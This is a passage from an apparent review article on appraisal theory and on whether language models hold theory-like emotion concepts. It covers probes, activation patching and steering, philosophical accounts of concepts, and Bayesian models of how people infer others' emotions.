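# Appraisal structure and inferential relations among emotion representations in language models

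## Appraisal theory and the methods for reading a model's activations

Appraisal theory in psychology holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate, or appraise, their circumstances. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models. Such a model can often name the emotion that a person in a story would feel. Some of its internal states correspond to the evaluations that appraisal theorists describe, and changing those states can change the emotion the model names. It is still unclear whether the model has a theory-like concept of emotion that it uses to infer feelings from evaluations, or whether its representations only reflect which situations and feelings occur together in text. This question concerns how models represent and infer emotions, mostly those of others, and is separate from whether models feel anything.

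### What people evaluate

The psychologist Magda Arnold first used the word "appraisal" in this sense in 1960, for direct and intuitive judgements of whether something is good or bad for oneself. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (Ellsworth and Scherer, 2003) describes how several researchers took up the idea in the 1980s, largely independently, and listed the evaluations that separate one emotion from another. Each evaluation is a scale, called an appraisal dimension. The lists differ in length and wording but overlap a good deal.

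One list came from Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. In 1985 they asked people to recall a time when they had felt a particular emotion, and then to rate how they had seen the situation. They had proposed eight dimensions and covered 15 emotions. People's ratings fell into six independent dimensions, because people hardly separated being responsible for an event from being in control of it. The dimensions that matter most for the work on language models are these:

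- *Pleasantness*: how pleasant or unpleasant it was to be in the situation.
- *Goal-congruence*: whether the event helped or blocked what the person wanted. Smith and Ellsworth asked about obstacles; other theorists speak of goal conduciveness.
- *Self-agency and other-agency*: whether the person, or somebody else, brought the event about or controlled it.
- *Situational control*: how far circumstances beyond anyone's control decided what happened.
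- *Certainty*: how well the person understood what was going on. Predictability, which is about what would happen next, later turned out to be a separate scale.
- *Effort*: how much the person felt a need to exert themselves.

Pleasantness and goal-congruence seem similar, and theorists disagree about whether to distinguish them. Ellsworth and Scherer do, giving the example of one's favourite music, which is pleasant even when it interferes with concentration.

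These are typical profiles of six emotions. An asterisk marks a link found in the 1985 study but not in a later study by the same two psychologists. A dash means the sources used here give no distinctive value.

| Emotion | Pleasantness and goals | Who or what is responsible or in control | Certainty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Pleasant, helps goals | – | – | – |
| Pride | Pleasant | Oneself* | High | High |
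| Anger | Unpleasant, goal blocked | Another person | Moderate* | High* |
| Guilt | Unpleasant, goal blocked | Oneself | – | High* |
| Sadness | Unpleasant, goal blocked | Circumstances | Moderately low* | – |
| Fear | Unpleasant, goal blocked | Circumstances, less strongly | Low | High* |

*From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) is the source of most of the entries. It reviews the 1985 study and adds a new one. The new study found no link between pride and self-agency, but this is weak evidence against one because the study covered only unpleasant events. Its pride scale also included feeling challenged and confident, which may explain the high effort associated with pride. The link between joy and goals comes from *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023). Annotators read 241 posts from a Covid-19 support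 forum and judged how the writers saw their situations. They gave higher goal-conduciveness ratings to posts that expressed joy or trust than to posts that expressed other emotions.

In Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study of 15 emotions, pleasantness best distinguished the emotions overall. It did little to distinguish the unpleasant emotions from each other, and agency was the best dimension for telling those apart.

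Suppose a parked car rolls down a hill and hits a wall. If the owner remembers that she forgot the handbrake, she feels guilty. If her brother had borrowed the car and forgotten the brake, the damage is the same, but she is likely to be angry with him. If the brake cable snapped and nobody could have foreseen it, appraisal theory predicts sadness more than guilt or anger.

Ellsworth and Smith tested this kind of prediction on 240 Stanford undergraduates. They named an appraisal, rather than an emotion as in the earlier procedure, and asked each student to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted it, such as a time when "someone else was responsible for what was happening". The students rated the experience on the appraisal scales and then rated how strongly 25 emotion words had applied, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Guilt averaged 5.00 for events that students attributed to themselves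 and 2.97 for events that they attributed to someone else. Anger was higher when they attributed the event to someone else (5.80) than when they attributed it to themselves (4.51).

Those differences are clear, but 4.51 is still a fair amount of anger about something one caused oneself. The recalled episodes were emotionally mixed, with only 15 of the 240 students reporting a single emotion and an average of nearly four. Some predictions also had weak support. Students who recalled an uncertain situation reported somewhat more fear than those who recalled a certain one (6.15 against 5.08), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Sadness was higher when circumstances were in control, but that difference disappeared after adjusting for unpleasantness, obstacles and importance. All nine appraisal scales together accounted for about 36% of the variation in anger, 25% in guilt, 23%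 in fear and 4% in hope, so appraisals are informative about emotions but leave most of the variation in these four unexplained.

Hundreds of other studies have looked for such links, using different lists of dimensions and mostly qualitative predictions about which appraisal goes with which emotion. Yeo and Ong (2024) pooled results from this literature statistically in a meta-analysis, *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*. They also surveyed the dimensions that theorists had proposed, and Zhan and colleagues drew a condensed list of 24 from that survey. Researchers in the field agree that appraisals and emotions go together, but the strength of the link has to be measured for each pair, as the gap between anger and hope suggests.

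### Causes of emotions, or parts of them

Many appraisal theorists say that appraisals cause emotions. For example, the car's owner judges that her brother is to blame, and the judgement makes her angry. Others say that appraisals are parts of emotions. As Ellsworth and Scherer explain this view, the experience of fear is partly the feeling of paying close attention, of something being bad, and of not knowing what is happening or whether one can cope. There is then no point at which evaluation ends and emotion begins. A person is already somewhat emotional after the first evaluation, and the feeling changes as they make more evaluations.

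These views are hard to test against each other experimentally. Ellsworth and Scherer point out that the answer depends on what one counts as an emotion. In *Appraisal is Transactional, Not All-inclusive, and Cognitive in a Broad Sense*, the psychologist Agnes Moors, who defends the causal view, calls appraisal the proximal cause of emotion, meaning the last step before it. An event may threaten someone's goals, but it produces an emotion only if the person sees it as a threat. Moors concedes that nobody can observe this step directly. Psychologists have to infer it from people's responses, which they often also count as part of the emotion. On some readings of "cause" and "part", the two views are compatible.

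Whether blame causes anger or is part of it matters less when inferring what another person feels. "She blames him" supports "she is angry" equally well in either case, and a language model could use this inference without taking a position on the dispute. The dispute does affect how to interpret people's ratings, since someone who remembers being angry may report blame because blame belongs to their idea of anger.

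### The crowd-enVENT dataset

To look for appraisals inside a model, researchers need many event descriptions labeled with both emotions and appraisals. The main source is crowd-enVENT (Troiano et al., 2023), a dataset of 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. For each event, the person who experienced it reported one of 13 emotion labels and rated the event on five-point appraisal scales.

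*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses 23 appraisal variables from the dataset, including how pleasant the event was, how far the writer or somebody else caused it (self-agency and other-agency), and how predictable or sudden it was. A description of the runaway car would come with a label such as "guilt" and probably a high rating for self-agency and a low one for pleasantness. The data show the familiar pattern. People who reported anger typically rated other-agency high and pleasantness low, and both guilt and pride went with high self-agency.

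First-person labels have the advantage that the person who had the emotion chose the word. But the same person also supplied the story and the appraisals, so the story, label and appraisals may agree partly because of what people believe about emotions in general. Anger and other-agency also occur together so regularly in the data that a method for detecting one can easily detect the other.

### Layers and hidden states

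A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. After each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. This list is the hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention unit, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward unit, which processes each token's numbers on their own. For token $t$ at layer $l$,

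$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. Because every layer adds to a running total, researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream.

Tak and colleagues give the model an event description and word the prompt so that the next token should be an emotion name. The model produces that name from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, so that state is the natural place to look.

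### Probes and cosine similarity

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that takes a hidden state and predicts some property of the input. To train an emotion probe, researchers run the model on thousands of labelled descriptions, store the hidden states, and fit

$$\hat{y} = W^{\top}x + b,$$

where $x$ is the stored hidden state, $\hat{y}$ holds one score per emotion, and fitting adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ until the right emotion tends to get the highest score. The model itself stays as it was. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on descriptions that they kept out of the fitting.

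Each column of $W$ has as many entries as the hidden state, so we can treat it as a direction in the space of hidden states. The column for anger is an emotion vector for anger. Fitting the same kind of formula to people's ratings of an appraisal such as other-agency gives an appraisal vector, and moving a hidden state along that vector raises the predicted rating.

Once there are vectors for both, one can ask how they lie relative to each other. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

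$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If appraisal theory describes how a model arranges emotions, the anger vector should have a positive cosine with the other-agency vector and a negative cosine with the pleasantness vector.

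A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can pick out information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with its target. For example, if nearly all the high other-agency stories in its training data are angry, a probe for other-agency can do well by detecting anger. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. Two vectors may point in similar directions because the model infers one property from the other or because the two properties occur in the same stories, and cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations.

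### Patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Activation patching does this with a swap. One runs the model on a source description, for example one about guilt, and stores a hidden state or the output of one unit. One then runs it on a target description about something else, and at the matching place puts in the stored numbers:

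$$x_t^{(l)} \leftarrow \hat{x}_t^{(l)},$$

where $\hat{x}$ comes from the source. The rest of the run continues as usual. If the model now answers "guilt" for the target, the swapped part carried something that decides the answer.

The smallest of the ten models that Tak and colleagues tested was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Its emotion probe's accuracy stopped rising at about layer 10. Swapping hidden states had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onwards it usually transferred the source's emotion. Much of that late success is unsurprising, since by then the swap copies a hidden state that already contains the answer. Swapping the output of the attention units is more informative because it worked only around layers 9 to 11, which suggests that the model gathers the story's emotional content into the last token in those layers.

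Probes read the emotion from the feed-forward units' outputs about as well as from the hidden states, and their accuracy changes little after the middle layers. But swapping those outputs changed the answer only in a band of mostly middle layers, which suggests that the model doesn't use the emotion information everywhere it is present. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the running total may already hold enough of the old answer to outweigh one new contribution.

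Steering is a second way to intervene. Here one adds a chosen vector $v$ to the hidden state while the model runs,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets how strong the push is and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Patching replaces a whole bundle of numbers, with everything about the source story that they carry. Steering is more selective, at least in intention. One can take a story for which the model answers "sadness", add the vector for self-agency, and see whether the answer moves to "guilt", as the theory says it should.

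If it does, the later layers respond to that direction, so it affects the model's computation as well as being readable by a probe. But a vector that predicts self-agency ratings may also partly encode guilt, because people who feel guilty tend to give high self-agency ratings. Adding the vector could then raise the score for "guilt" directly, without the model inferring guilt from who was responsible.

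## What would make an emotion concept theory-like

Deciding whether a model infers guilt from responsibility requires an account of what it means to reason with a concept. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how people do this. The most useful position here is the theory theory of concepts, which holds that people's concepts belong to bodies of knowledge about how and why things happen.

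### Definitions, prototypes and theories

Philosophers traditionally took a concept to be a definition. The concept of a bachelor consists of the concepts *unmarried* and *man*, and it applies to whoever is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives two main reasons why this "classical theory" lost support. Philosophers have found hardly any definitions that survive counterexamples, and after decades of work they still do not agree on one for knowledge. Psychologists also found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. People consider apples more typical of fruit than plums, for example, and they classify apples as fruit more quickly. The classical theory is consistent with these findings but does not explain them.

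Prototype theory explains categorisation by similarity. Something falls under a concept if it has enough of the features that members tend to have. A prototype of anger might include an insult, a raised voice and an urge to hit back, and a reader would recognise an angry character by how many of these features the character showed. The theory explains quick judgements well, but people's considered judgements can go against appearances. If surgeons alter a dog until it looks like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog.

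Theory theorists take the dog case as evidence that even children have a rudimentary theory of biology, in which being a dog depends on hidden properties. In their view, concepts are related to each other the way terms in a scientific theory are. "Mass", for example, gets its meaning from its place in mechanics, alongside "force" and "acceleration". Deciding what falls under a concept is then a little like explaining evidence.

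The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin influentially argued for this view in 1985. They pointed out that any two things are alike in endless ways, so similarity can't explain how people group things unless something else determines which likenesses matter. In one of their examples, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, and people may conclude that he is drunk. Jumping into pools isn't a typical feature of drunkenness, but people know that alcohol impairs judgement, which would explain the jump. Similarly, taking down every photograph in the house isn't a typical feature of grief, but a reader who learns that a widower has done it can work out why.

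Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman applied the idea to children's understanding of minds. On their account, a child has a theory that links what people see, believe, want and do. She uses it to predict and explain behaviour and to interpret new evidence, and revises it when evidence contradicts it. Other theory theorists have argued that children's concepts of living things and of matter also change as scientific concepts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many of the proposed cases as controversial and a few as plausible, such as children's learning to tell weight from density. These claims are about how people acquire concepts, whereas the question here is how language models use them. A model could learn a theory in one long training run, never revise it, and still reason with it.

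Theory theorists also objected to how prototypes are learned and used. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes it, prototypes form through simple statistical association, adjust passively to new examples, and are activated by resemblance, with little role for reflection. A language model could still learn more than prototypes from the statistics of text. Representing what causes what in a story makes the story easier to predict, so training on prediction could produce something like a theory. Whether it has done so in a given model is an empirical question.

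In a view closely related to prototype theory, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes many concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, so that similar things lie close together. Emotions fit easily into a space of valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is), where fear lies near anger and far from contentment. This is the easiest view to apply to a language model, because its hidden states are already points in a space. Closeness in the space measures how similar two emotions are, but not what causes either one.

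### How much a map can do

A correlational layout is an arrangement of representations that mirrors which emotions, situations and appraisals go together, in a system that does not use the appraisals to work out the emotion. The best argument for explaining a model's abilities this way starts from an analogy with maps. With a map of France, one can say which towns are near Lyon, which are further north, and whether Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille, and can answer thousands of similar questions correctly. The surveyors did not have to infer one town's position from another's. They plotted each town where it belonged, and the relations between towns follow from those positions.

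A model could treat emotions in the same way. Let $h$ be the hidden state after a story, $w_i$ the emotion vector for emotion $i$, and $v_j$ the appraisal vector for dimension $j$. In a pure layout the emotion score and the appraisal rating are two separate readings of the same state:

$$e_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad a_j = v_j \cdot h.$$

The formula for the emotion doesn't include the appraisal $a_j$. But if training has put stories about anger in the same part of the space as stories in which somebody else is to blame, the vectors for anger and other-agency will point in similar directions, and much of what appraisal theory predicts will still hold. Readings of both vectors can be accurate for new stories, the cosines will have the right signs, and mixed cases will fall in between.

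Steering can also succeed. Adding $\alpha v_j$ to the hidden state changes the emotion score by

$$\alpha \, (w_i \cdot v_j),$$

which is positive for a positive $\alpha$ whenever the two vectors have a positive cosine. Pushing other-agency up would then raise the score for anger without any inference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of mental representation cites a related example from Daniel Dennett about a chess-playing computer. It may make sense to say that the computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even when its program contains no representation with that content. Similarly, a model may answer questions as if it believed that blame leads to anger, without any internal step from blame to anger.

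A layout is also the simpler hypothesis, since it requires only the correlations in text. Evidence for a theory-like concept must therefore be something a layout would be unlikely to produce.

### Five tests

A concept is theory-like if its use depends on causal or explanatory knowledge. For emotions, that knowledge is the everyday understanding that people evaluate events in light of what they want and believe, and that these evaluations affect what they feel and do. A system that reasons with this knowledge should pass five tests.

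1. *Mediation*: the situation changes the inferred emotion by way of the inferred appraisal. Suppose a colleague presents Lena's slides as his own work, and a model infers that she is angry because it has inferred that she blames him. If an experimenter holds the inferred blame at the level of a harmless story, much of the inferred anger should disappear, even though the words of the story are the same.

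2. *Combination*: appraisals act together as the theory predicts. Being responsible for a burnt dinner supports guilt, and being responsible for a splendid one supports pride. The effect of responsibility depends on whether the outcome was good.

3. *Both directions*: the system can also reason from an emotion back to appraisals, beliefs and desires, and on to likely actions. Maya opens her exam results, sees that she has passed, and is disappointed. She probably wanted a better mark, and she may ask about taking the exam again.

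4. *Transfer*: the relations hold in unfamiliar situations and when the wording is nearly constant. On an imaginary island, a white shell on the doorstep means that the neighbours have cancelled a debt, and a black shell means that they have doubled it. Ana owes them money and finds a white shell, so she should be relieved. If the colours swap meanings she should be dismayed, although almost every word is the same.

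5. *Connection*: the inferred emotion depends on what the person wants and believes, including false beliefs. Ben's team has won the final, but he has misread the score and thinks that it lost. He should be unhappy until somebody corrects him.

A layout could pass some of these more easily than others. The mediation test is the most direct, because it asks about the step that a layout lacks. Write the inferred emotion as $f(s, a(s))$, where $s$ is the situation and $a(s)$ the appraisal that the model infers from it. When the situation changes from $s$ to $s'$, the effect that runs through the appraisal is

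$$f(s, a(s')) - f(s, a(s)).$$

In a pure layout $f$ ignores the appraisal, so this difference is zero. For a theory-like concept it must be large, though the situation can also have a direct effect. For example, people may associate funerals with sadness without thinking about who or what was in control. In practice, it is hard to change the appraisal without changing anything else.

Mediation is also the only one of the five tests that requires looking inside the system. Some philosophers think a concept is an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, having the concept of a cat might consist in being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Someone who holds this view could accept good performance on the other four tests as enough, however the system achieves it. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental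 representations, so for them it matters how the system uses those representations to reach an answer.

The combination test is easier than it looks. Let $p$ be 1 for a pleasant outcome and −1 for an unpleasant one, and let $r$ be 1 if the person is responsible and −1 if somebody else is. Now score four emotions by addition alone:

$$\text{pride} = p + r, \quad \text{guilt} = r - p, \quad \text{gratitude} = p - r, \quad \text{anger} = -p - r.$$

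In each of the four possible cases, the right emotion scores 2 and no other scores above 0, so a purely additive layout always gives the right label. A harder test compares effect sizes. When the dinner was splendid, more responsibility should add little or nothing to guilt, but in the additive scheme it adds as much as when the dinner was burnt.

A map also allows reasoning in both directions. If anger lies near betrayal, it is as easy to find betrayal from anger as the reverse. Maya's case is harder because passing an exam usually goes with joy, so explaining her reaction requires supposing something about what she wanted. A stock association between disappointment and high hopes would still supply part of the explanation, so the best test cases are ones in which the answer depends on the details.

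Stock associations give a model little help with the shell example, since nobody has written about white shells in that role. But a model might use the rule about shells to work out that Ana's debt is cancelled, then rely on a familiar association between cancelled debts and relief. Its success would show that it understood the situation, but would be weaker evidence about its concept of relief. Transfer is therefore most informative when combined with evidence of mediation.

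False beliefs separate what happened from how the person sees it. A model that only associates winning with joy would wrongly predict that Ben is happy. Passing this test requires a concept of belief, but that concept may not depend on a theory. Leslie (2000) says that people acquire commonsense "theories" in the sense of abstract knowledge and opinions, for example about ghosts or about what makes beliefs false. He argues that the concept of belief comes before any such theory of belief. If he is right, a model could track Ben's mistake without having a theory of belief. It would still need to connect unhappiness with Ben's belief that he lost and his desire not to lose.

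All five tests concern people's everyday theory of emotion, which may be wrong. Russell (2003) points out that people's intuitive ideas about their own psychology may be right or wrong, and that scientists need to check each one before using it. A model that reasoned from a mistaken everyday theory would still have theory-like concepts. The standard for the combination test is therefore what people infer from appraisals, even where a psychologist would correct them.

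### Does inference fix a concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended conceptual atomism, the view that a concept's content depends on how it is related to the world, not on its relations to other concepts or the inferences people draw with it. Atomists extend an argument that Saul Kripke made about names. Suppose all most people believe about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt really discovered it and Gödel stole the work. People who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, so their belief about the discovery can't determine whom they mean. If concepts work in the same way, a system could fail all five tests and still have the concept of anger.

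An atomist can accept this and still find the tests useful, because they test whether a concept is theory-like, not whether the system has the concept at all. Atomism leaves plenty of room for psychological structure. For example, *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) suggests that a concept may have an atomic core linked to several kinds of structure. The core determines what the concept refers to, a prototype is used for quick classification, and a theory is used for considered reasoning. Under this proposal, the tests show whether a model has the theory.

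If atomism is right, drawing all the right inferences about anger would not establish that a model's representation refers to anger. The model's only causal contact with anger may be through what people have written, and atomists would have to decide whether that is enough for reference.

A second objection is about which inferences count. If a concept gets its content from its role in a theory, and every belief in the theory contributes to that role, then any difference in belief is a difference in concept. Two people with different opinions about anger would have different concepts of it, and one person's concept would change whenever she learned something new. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this problem, known as holism, in 1992. On this view, no language model would share our concept of anger, but people would not share one with each other either.

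The obvious reply is that only some inferences help determine a concept's content, but this requires a way to identify them. Developmental psychologist Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, defends a "dual factor" theory, in which content depends partly on a concept's connection to the world and partly on its role in thought. She also suggests a way to approach the question of which parts of that role determine content.

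Anger shows how hard the choice can be. Clore and Ortony (1991), in *What More Is There to Emotion Concepts Than Prototypes?*, say that perceiving an injustice or a blameworthy act is a necessary feature of anger. That is plausible if people can also blame themselves. It doesn't imply that someone else must be responsible, and the students in Ellsworth and Smith's study reported a fair amount of anger about events they had caused. A test that allowed anger only with high other-agency would fail those students too.

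It is safer to measure how strongly each appraisal supports each emotion in people, and then how closely a model matches them. Researchers can do this without deciding which inferences define anger, as long as they give people and models the same stories and rating scales. The comparison measures a degree of similarity, so it does not require the model and a person to share exactly the same concept.

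### Do people's emotion concepts pass?

The five tests would be unfair if people's own emotion concepts worked mainly by resemblance, and there is good evidence that resemblance plays a part. After psychologists had failed to define emotion by necessary and sufficient conditions, Fehr's *Prototype categorization of emotion* tested an account based on the clearest examples. Russell and Fehr (1994), in *Fuzzy Concepts in a Fuzzy Hierarchy*, had people rate possible kinds of anger, such as fury, jealousy and annoyance, and concluded that membership in the category is graded and its borders are fuzzy. The subcategories also did not form a true hierarchy, in which every case of a subcategory would be a case of anger.

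Russell argued in 1990 that emotion concepts are best understood as prototypes. Clore and Ortony replied that people do have prototypes of emotions, but that one can infer little from graded membership about what else a concept contains. People also judge some odd numbers to be better examples than others, although "odd number" has an exact definition.

Clore and Ortony's example is the concept of a great-grandmother. The prototype is small and frail, with thin silvery hair. But people also know why great-grandmothers tend to look like that. A great-grandmother is the mother of a grandparent, so she must be old. Someone with only the prototype could not explain why great-grandmothers tend to look that way, and would have trouble recognizing one who looked nothing like the prototype. They say that people with only prototypes would be "unintelligent pattern recognition machines".

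People use prototypes to identify things quickly, and theories to reason, explain, and handle cases in which resemblance misleads. Relying on appearances makes sense most of the time because they usually go with the deeper properties. For example, someone who sees what looks like a five-dollar bill takes it to be legal tender without checking what makes it so.

Clore and Ortony's argument makes it plausible that emotion concepts have a theoretical part, but they support it with examples rather than a new experiment. Naming the emotion in an ordinary story is an identification task, which people and language models could both do by resemblance. High accuracy on such stories is therefore weak evidence about the theoretical part. To test for it, researchers need stories like Ben's or Maya's, in which the most typical answer is wrong.

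A prototype can also be a script, a typical sequence of events. In Russell's script for anger, somebody commits an intentional and harmful offence, and the victim scowls, feels tense, wants retribution, loses control and strikes out. A script has some order, and one can follow it backwards from a scowl to an offence, so it would meet part of the test of reasoning in both directions. It helps less when a case departs from the usual sequence, as when the victim wrongly believes that an offence took place. Clore and Ortony also doubt that people agree on the script. Mild irritation involves little scowling or desire for revenge, and large surveys had found that aggression was uncommon in anger.

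In *Defining emotion concepts*, the linguist Wierzbicka (1992) rejects the claim that emotion concepts have fuzzy boundaries. She defines them by scenarios of thoughts, wants and feelings, using a small set of words that she takes to express universal meanings, such as "good", "bad", "do", "happen", "know" and "want". She holds that these scenarios give necessary and sufficient conditions for the concept, though not for the emotion itself. Several of the words correspond roughly to appraisal dimensions, "bad" to unpleasantness, "do" to agency, "know" to certainty and "want" to goals. If definitions like hers are right, appraisals are part of what emotion words mean, and a system that understood those words would have some grasp of how they relate to appraisals.

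### Why it is a matter of degree

Keil (2011), commenting on Carey's work, observes that people's real-world concepts often have heavily degraded internal content. Someone can use the word "anger" competently with only a vague idea of why blame leads to it. It would be odd to require a language model to have a complete theory when many people have only parts of one.

A system can also pass a test for some emotions and dimensions but not others. For example, it might use agency to tell guilt from anger but not use certainty to infer fear. Appraisals are also more closely tied to some emotions than to others. In Ellsworth and Smith's data, they explained far less of the variation in hope than in anger, so a model that connects appraisals only loosely to hope might be correct.

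In the simplest case, even the line between a layout and an inference is thin. Suppose that the emotion vector for anger is a weighted sum of appraisal vectors, $w_{\text{anger}} = \sum_j c_j v_j$. Then

$$e_{\text{anger}} = w_{\text{anger}} \cdot h = \sum_j c_j \, (v_j \cdot h) = \sum_j c_j a_j.$$

The anger score is now a weighted sum of the appraisal ratings. This could be described as a layout with overlapping directions or as a very simple calculation of anger from appraisals, and the geometry at one layer doesn't distinguish between the two. It would help to know whether the model represents the appraisals first and whether later layers use them as inputs. The calculation would be closer to a theory if it also let one appraisal change the effect of another and took false beliefs into account.

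Some philosophers, including Edouard Machery, would drop the word "concept" altogether. Machery argues that prototypes, theories and similar structures have too little in common to form one kind, and that researchers should study each separately. His view is controversial, but most of the question about language models remains even if he is right. Researchers can still ask which structure a model uses to label an ordinary story and which it uses to explain an unusual one.

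### The concept that a higher-order thought needs

How rich an emotion concept must be also matters to a dispute about consciousness. According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when one has a suitable thought that one is in that state, and a thought that one is angry requires some concept of anger. Critics object that infants and animals lack such concepts and so would have few or no conscious states. Rosenthal and Rocco Gennaro, who defends his own version of the theory, reply that simple concepts are enough. A creature needs some way of picking out the state and attributing it to itself, but it doesn't need to understand blame or false belief, so a system could fail most of the five tests and still have enough of a concept. Rosenthal holds, though, that what a state is like for someone depends on how the higher-order thought describes it, so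 someone who could think only "I feel bad" would be conscious of feeling bad but not of feeling guilty. Skill in attributing emotions to other people may show that a system has a richer concept than this, but a system that can think "Lena is angry" may never think "I am angry". Rosenthal also requires that the thought not seem to the person to rest on inference or observation. If a woman concludes that she must be angry only because her therapist says so, that conclusion doesn't make her anger conscious. People usually attribute emotions to others on the basis of evidence, and being good at that isn't evidence of the more direct self-attribution that the theory requires.

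## How people infer emotions from situations

People can rarely explain how they work out what someone else feels. Psychologists study this reasoning by writing a candidate theory of it as equations, using the equations to predict how people will judge a character's feelings, and comparing the predictions with their judgements. The equations describe what observers believe about emotions, whether or not those beliefs are true. The equations can also serve as a standard for language models, because a system that infers emotions as people do should reach similar answers from similar information.

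### Judging a gambler's feelings

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, had 100 people watch a stick figure spin a wheel with three cash prizes. After each spin they rated how strongly the character felt each of eight emotions, including happiness, anger and disappointment, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers tested seven features of the result, and three of them were enough to predict most of the emotions: the prize $w$, the prediction error, which is the prize minus the expected prize $E$, and the size of that error regardless of its sign. Surprise was an exception and also depended on how likely the result had been. The equation for happiness is

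$$\text{happiness} = c_0 + c_1 w + c_2 (w - E) + c_3 \lvert w - E \rvert.$$

When Ong and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, they estimated $c_1$ at 0.0405, $c_2$ at 0.036 and $c_3$ at −0.015. Because $c_3$ is negative, each dollar below the expected prize lowers happiness by 0.051 points, while each dollar above it raises happiness by only 0.021.

A player who wins $25 on a wheel with equally likely prizes of $25, $60 and $100 gets $36.67 less than the expected prize of $61.67. A player who wins $25 on a wheel with equally likely prizes of $5, $25 and $30 gets $5 more than the expected $20. The prize itself adds the same amount to both players' predicted happiness, but the disappointment lowers the first player's by 1.87 points and the small gain raises the second player's by 0.11. Observers should therefore rate the second player about two points happier. An observer who only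 associated bigger prizes with more happiness would rate them the same.

Observers also took near misses into account, though only slightly. They judged the player less happy if the pointer stopped just short of the $100 sector than if it stopped in the middle of the $60 sector. The difference was equivalent to losing about $2.

A second experiment asked for the reverse inference. A grey square hid the result, and 122 new observers saw sliders showing how the player felt. They then judged how likely each prize was. The researchers predicted these judgements from the first experiment with Bayes' rule,

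$$P(o \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid o)\,P(o)}{P(e)},$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $e$ the emotions. The rule weighs how well a prize would explain the feelings against how likely that prize was to begin with. On the first wheel above, the equation makes a player who won $100 about 5.7 points happier than one who won $25, so a delighted player probably won $100. If the $100 sector were only a sliver of the wheel, observers should be less confident of that.

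The predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.81. Judgements from two halves of the observers correlated at 0.90, so there was little room for a better fit. The researchers adjusted only one number to fit the new data, the amount of noise in the judgements. People therefore seem to use the same knowledge to infer feelings from prizes and prizes from feelings.

Observers can also combine an outcome with other evidence, such as a facial expression. In a third experiment, a Bayesian combination of the two correlated with people's judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the face alone and 0.69 for the prize alone. A fourth experiment replaced the faces with short exclamations. The combination again predicted people's judgements well, but the exclamation alone predicted them poorly when it was negative and followed a good prize. Observers who knew only that a player had said "dang"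 rated the player's happiness at 2.66. The rating was 8.18 for one good prize shown without an exclamation, and 8.75 when the player won that prize and said "dang". Ong and colleagues suggest that some people took the word as sarcasm or exaggeration, which their equations do not cover.

The wheel game is a narrow test of an emotion theory. A single dimension resembling valence accounted for 59% of the variation in the ratings. Nobody is to blame for a spin, so the game can't show how people use agency to separate guilt from anger. Ong and colleagues also assumed that every player wanted more money, which is reasonable in a gambling game but leaves out how people infer what someone wants.

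### Inferring what a player wanted

Facial expressions alone are ambiguous. Saxe and Houlihan (2017) argue in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind* that people attribute specific emotions to another person by inferring how she interprets an event in relation to her goals, beliefs, moral values and costs. An account of emotion concepts therefore needs to explain how people infer those other mental states.

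Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built such an account for a television game called "Split or Steal". Two players promise each other to share a pot of money, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. These are the payoffs for a pot of $100,000, with some of the emotions that observers predicted more strongly than they did when the first player had made the other choice:

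| First player | Second player | First player's winnings | More strongly predicted for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | $50,000 | Relief, gratitude |
| Steals | Splits | $100,000 | Guilt |
| Splits | Steals | Nothing | Envy, contempt |
| Steals | Steals | Nothing | Regret, guilt |

The bottom two rows have the same winnings but different emotions, so observers must be using more than the winnings. Houlihan and colleagues' computer model derives the emotions from the choices in three steps.

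*It infers beliefs and preferences from the choice.* The model starts with a theory of how players choose. A player values money, dislikes getting more than the other player, and dislikes getting less, each to some degree. Leaving reputation aside, the value of an outcome is

$$U = \omega_M\, v(M - \pi) - \omega_A\, v(A) - \omega_D\, v(D),$$

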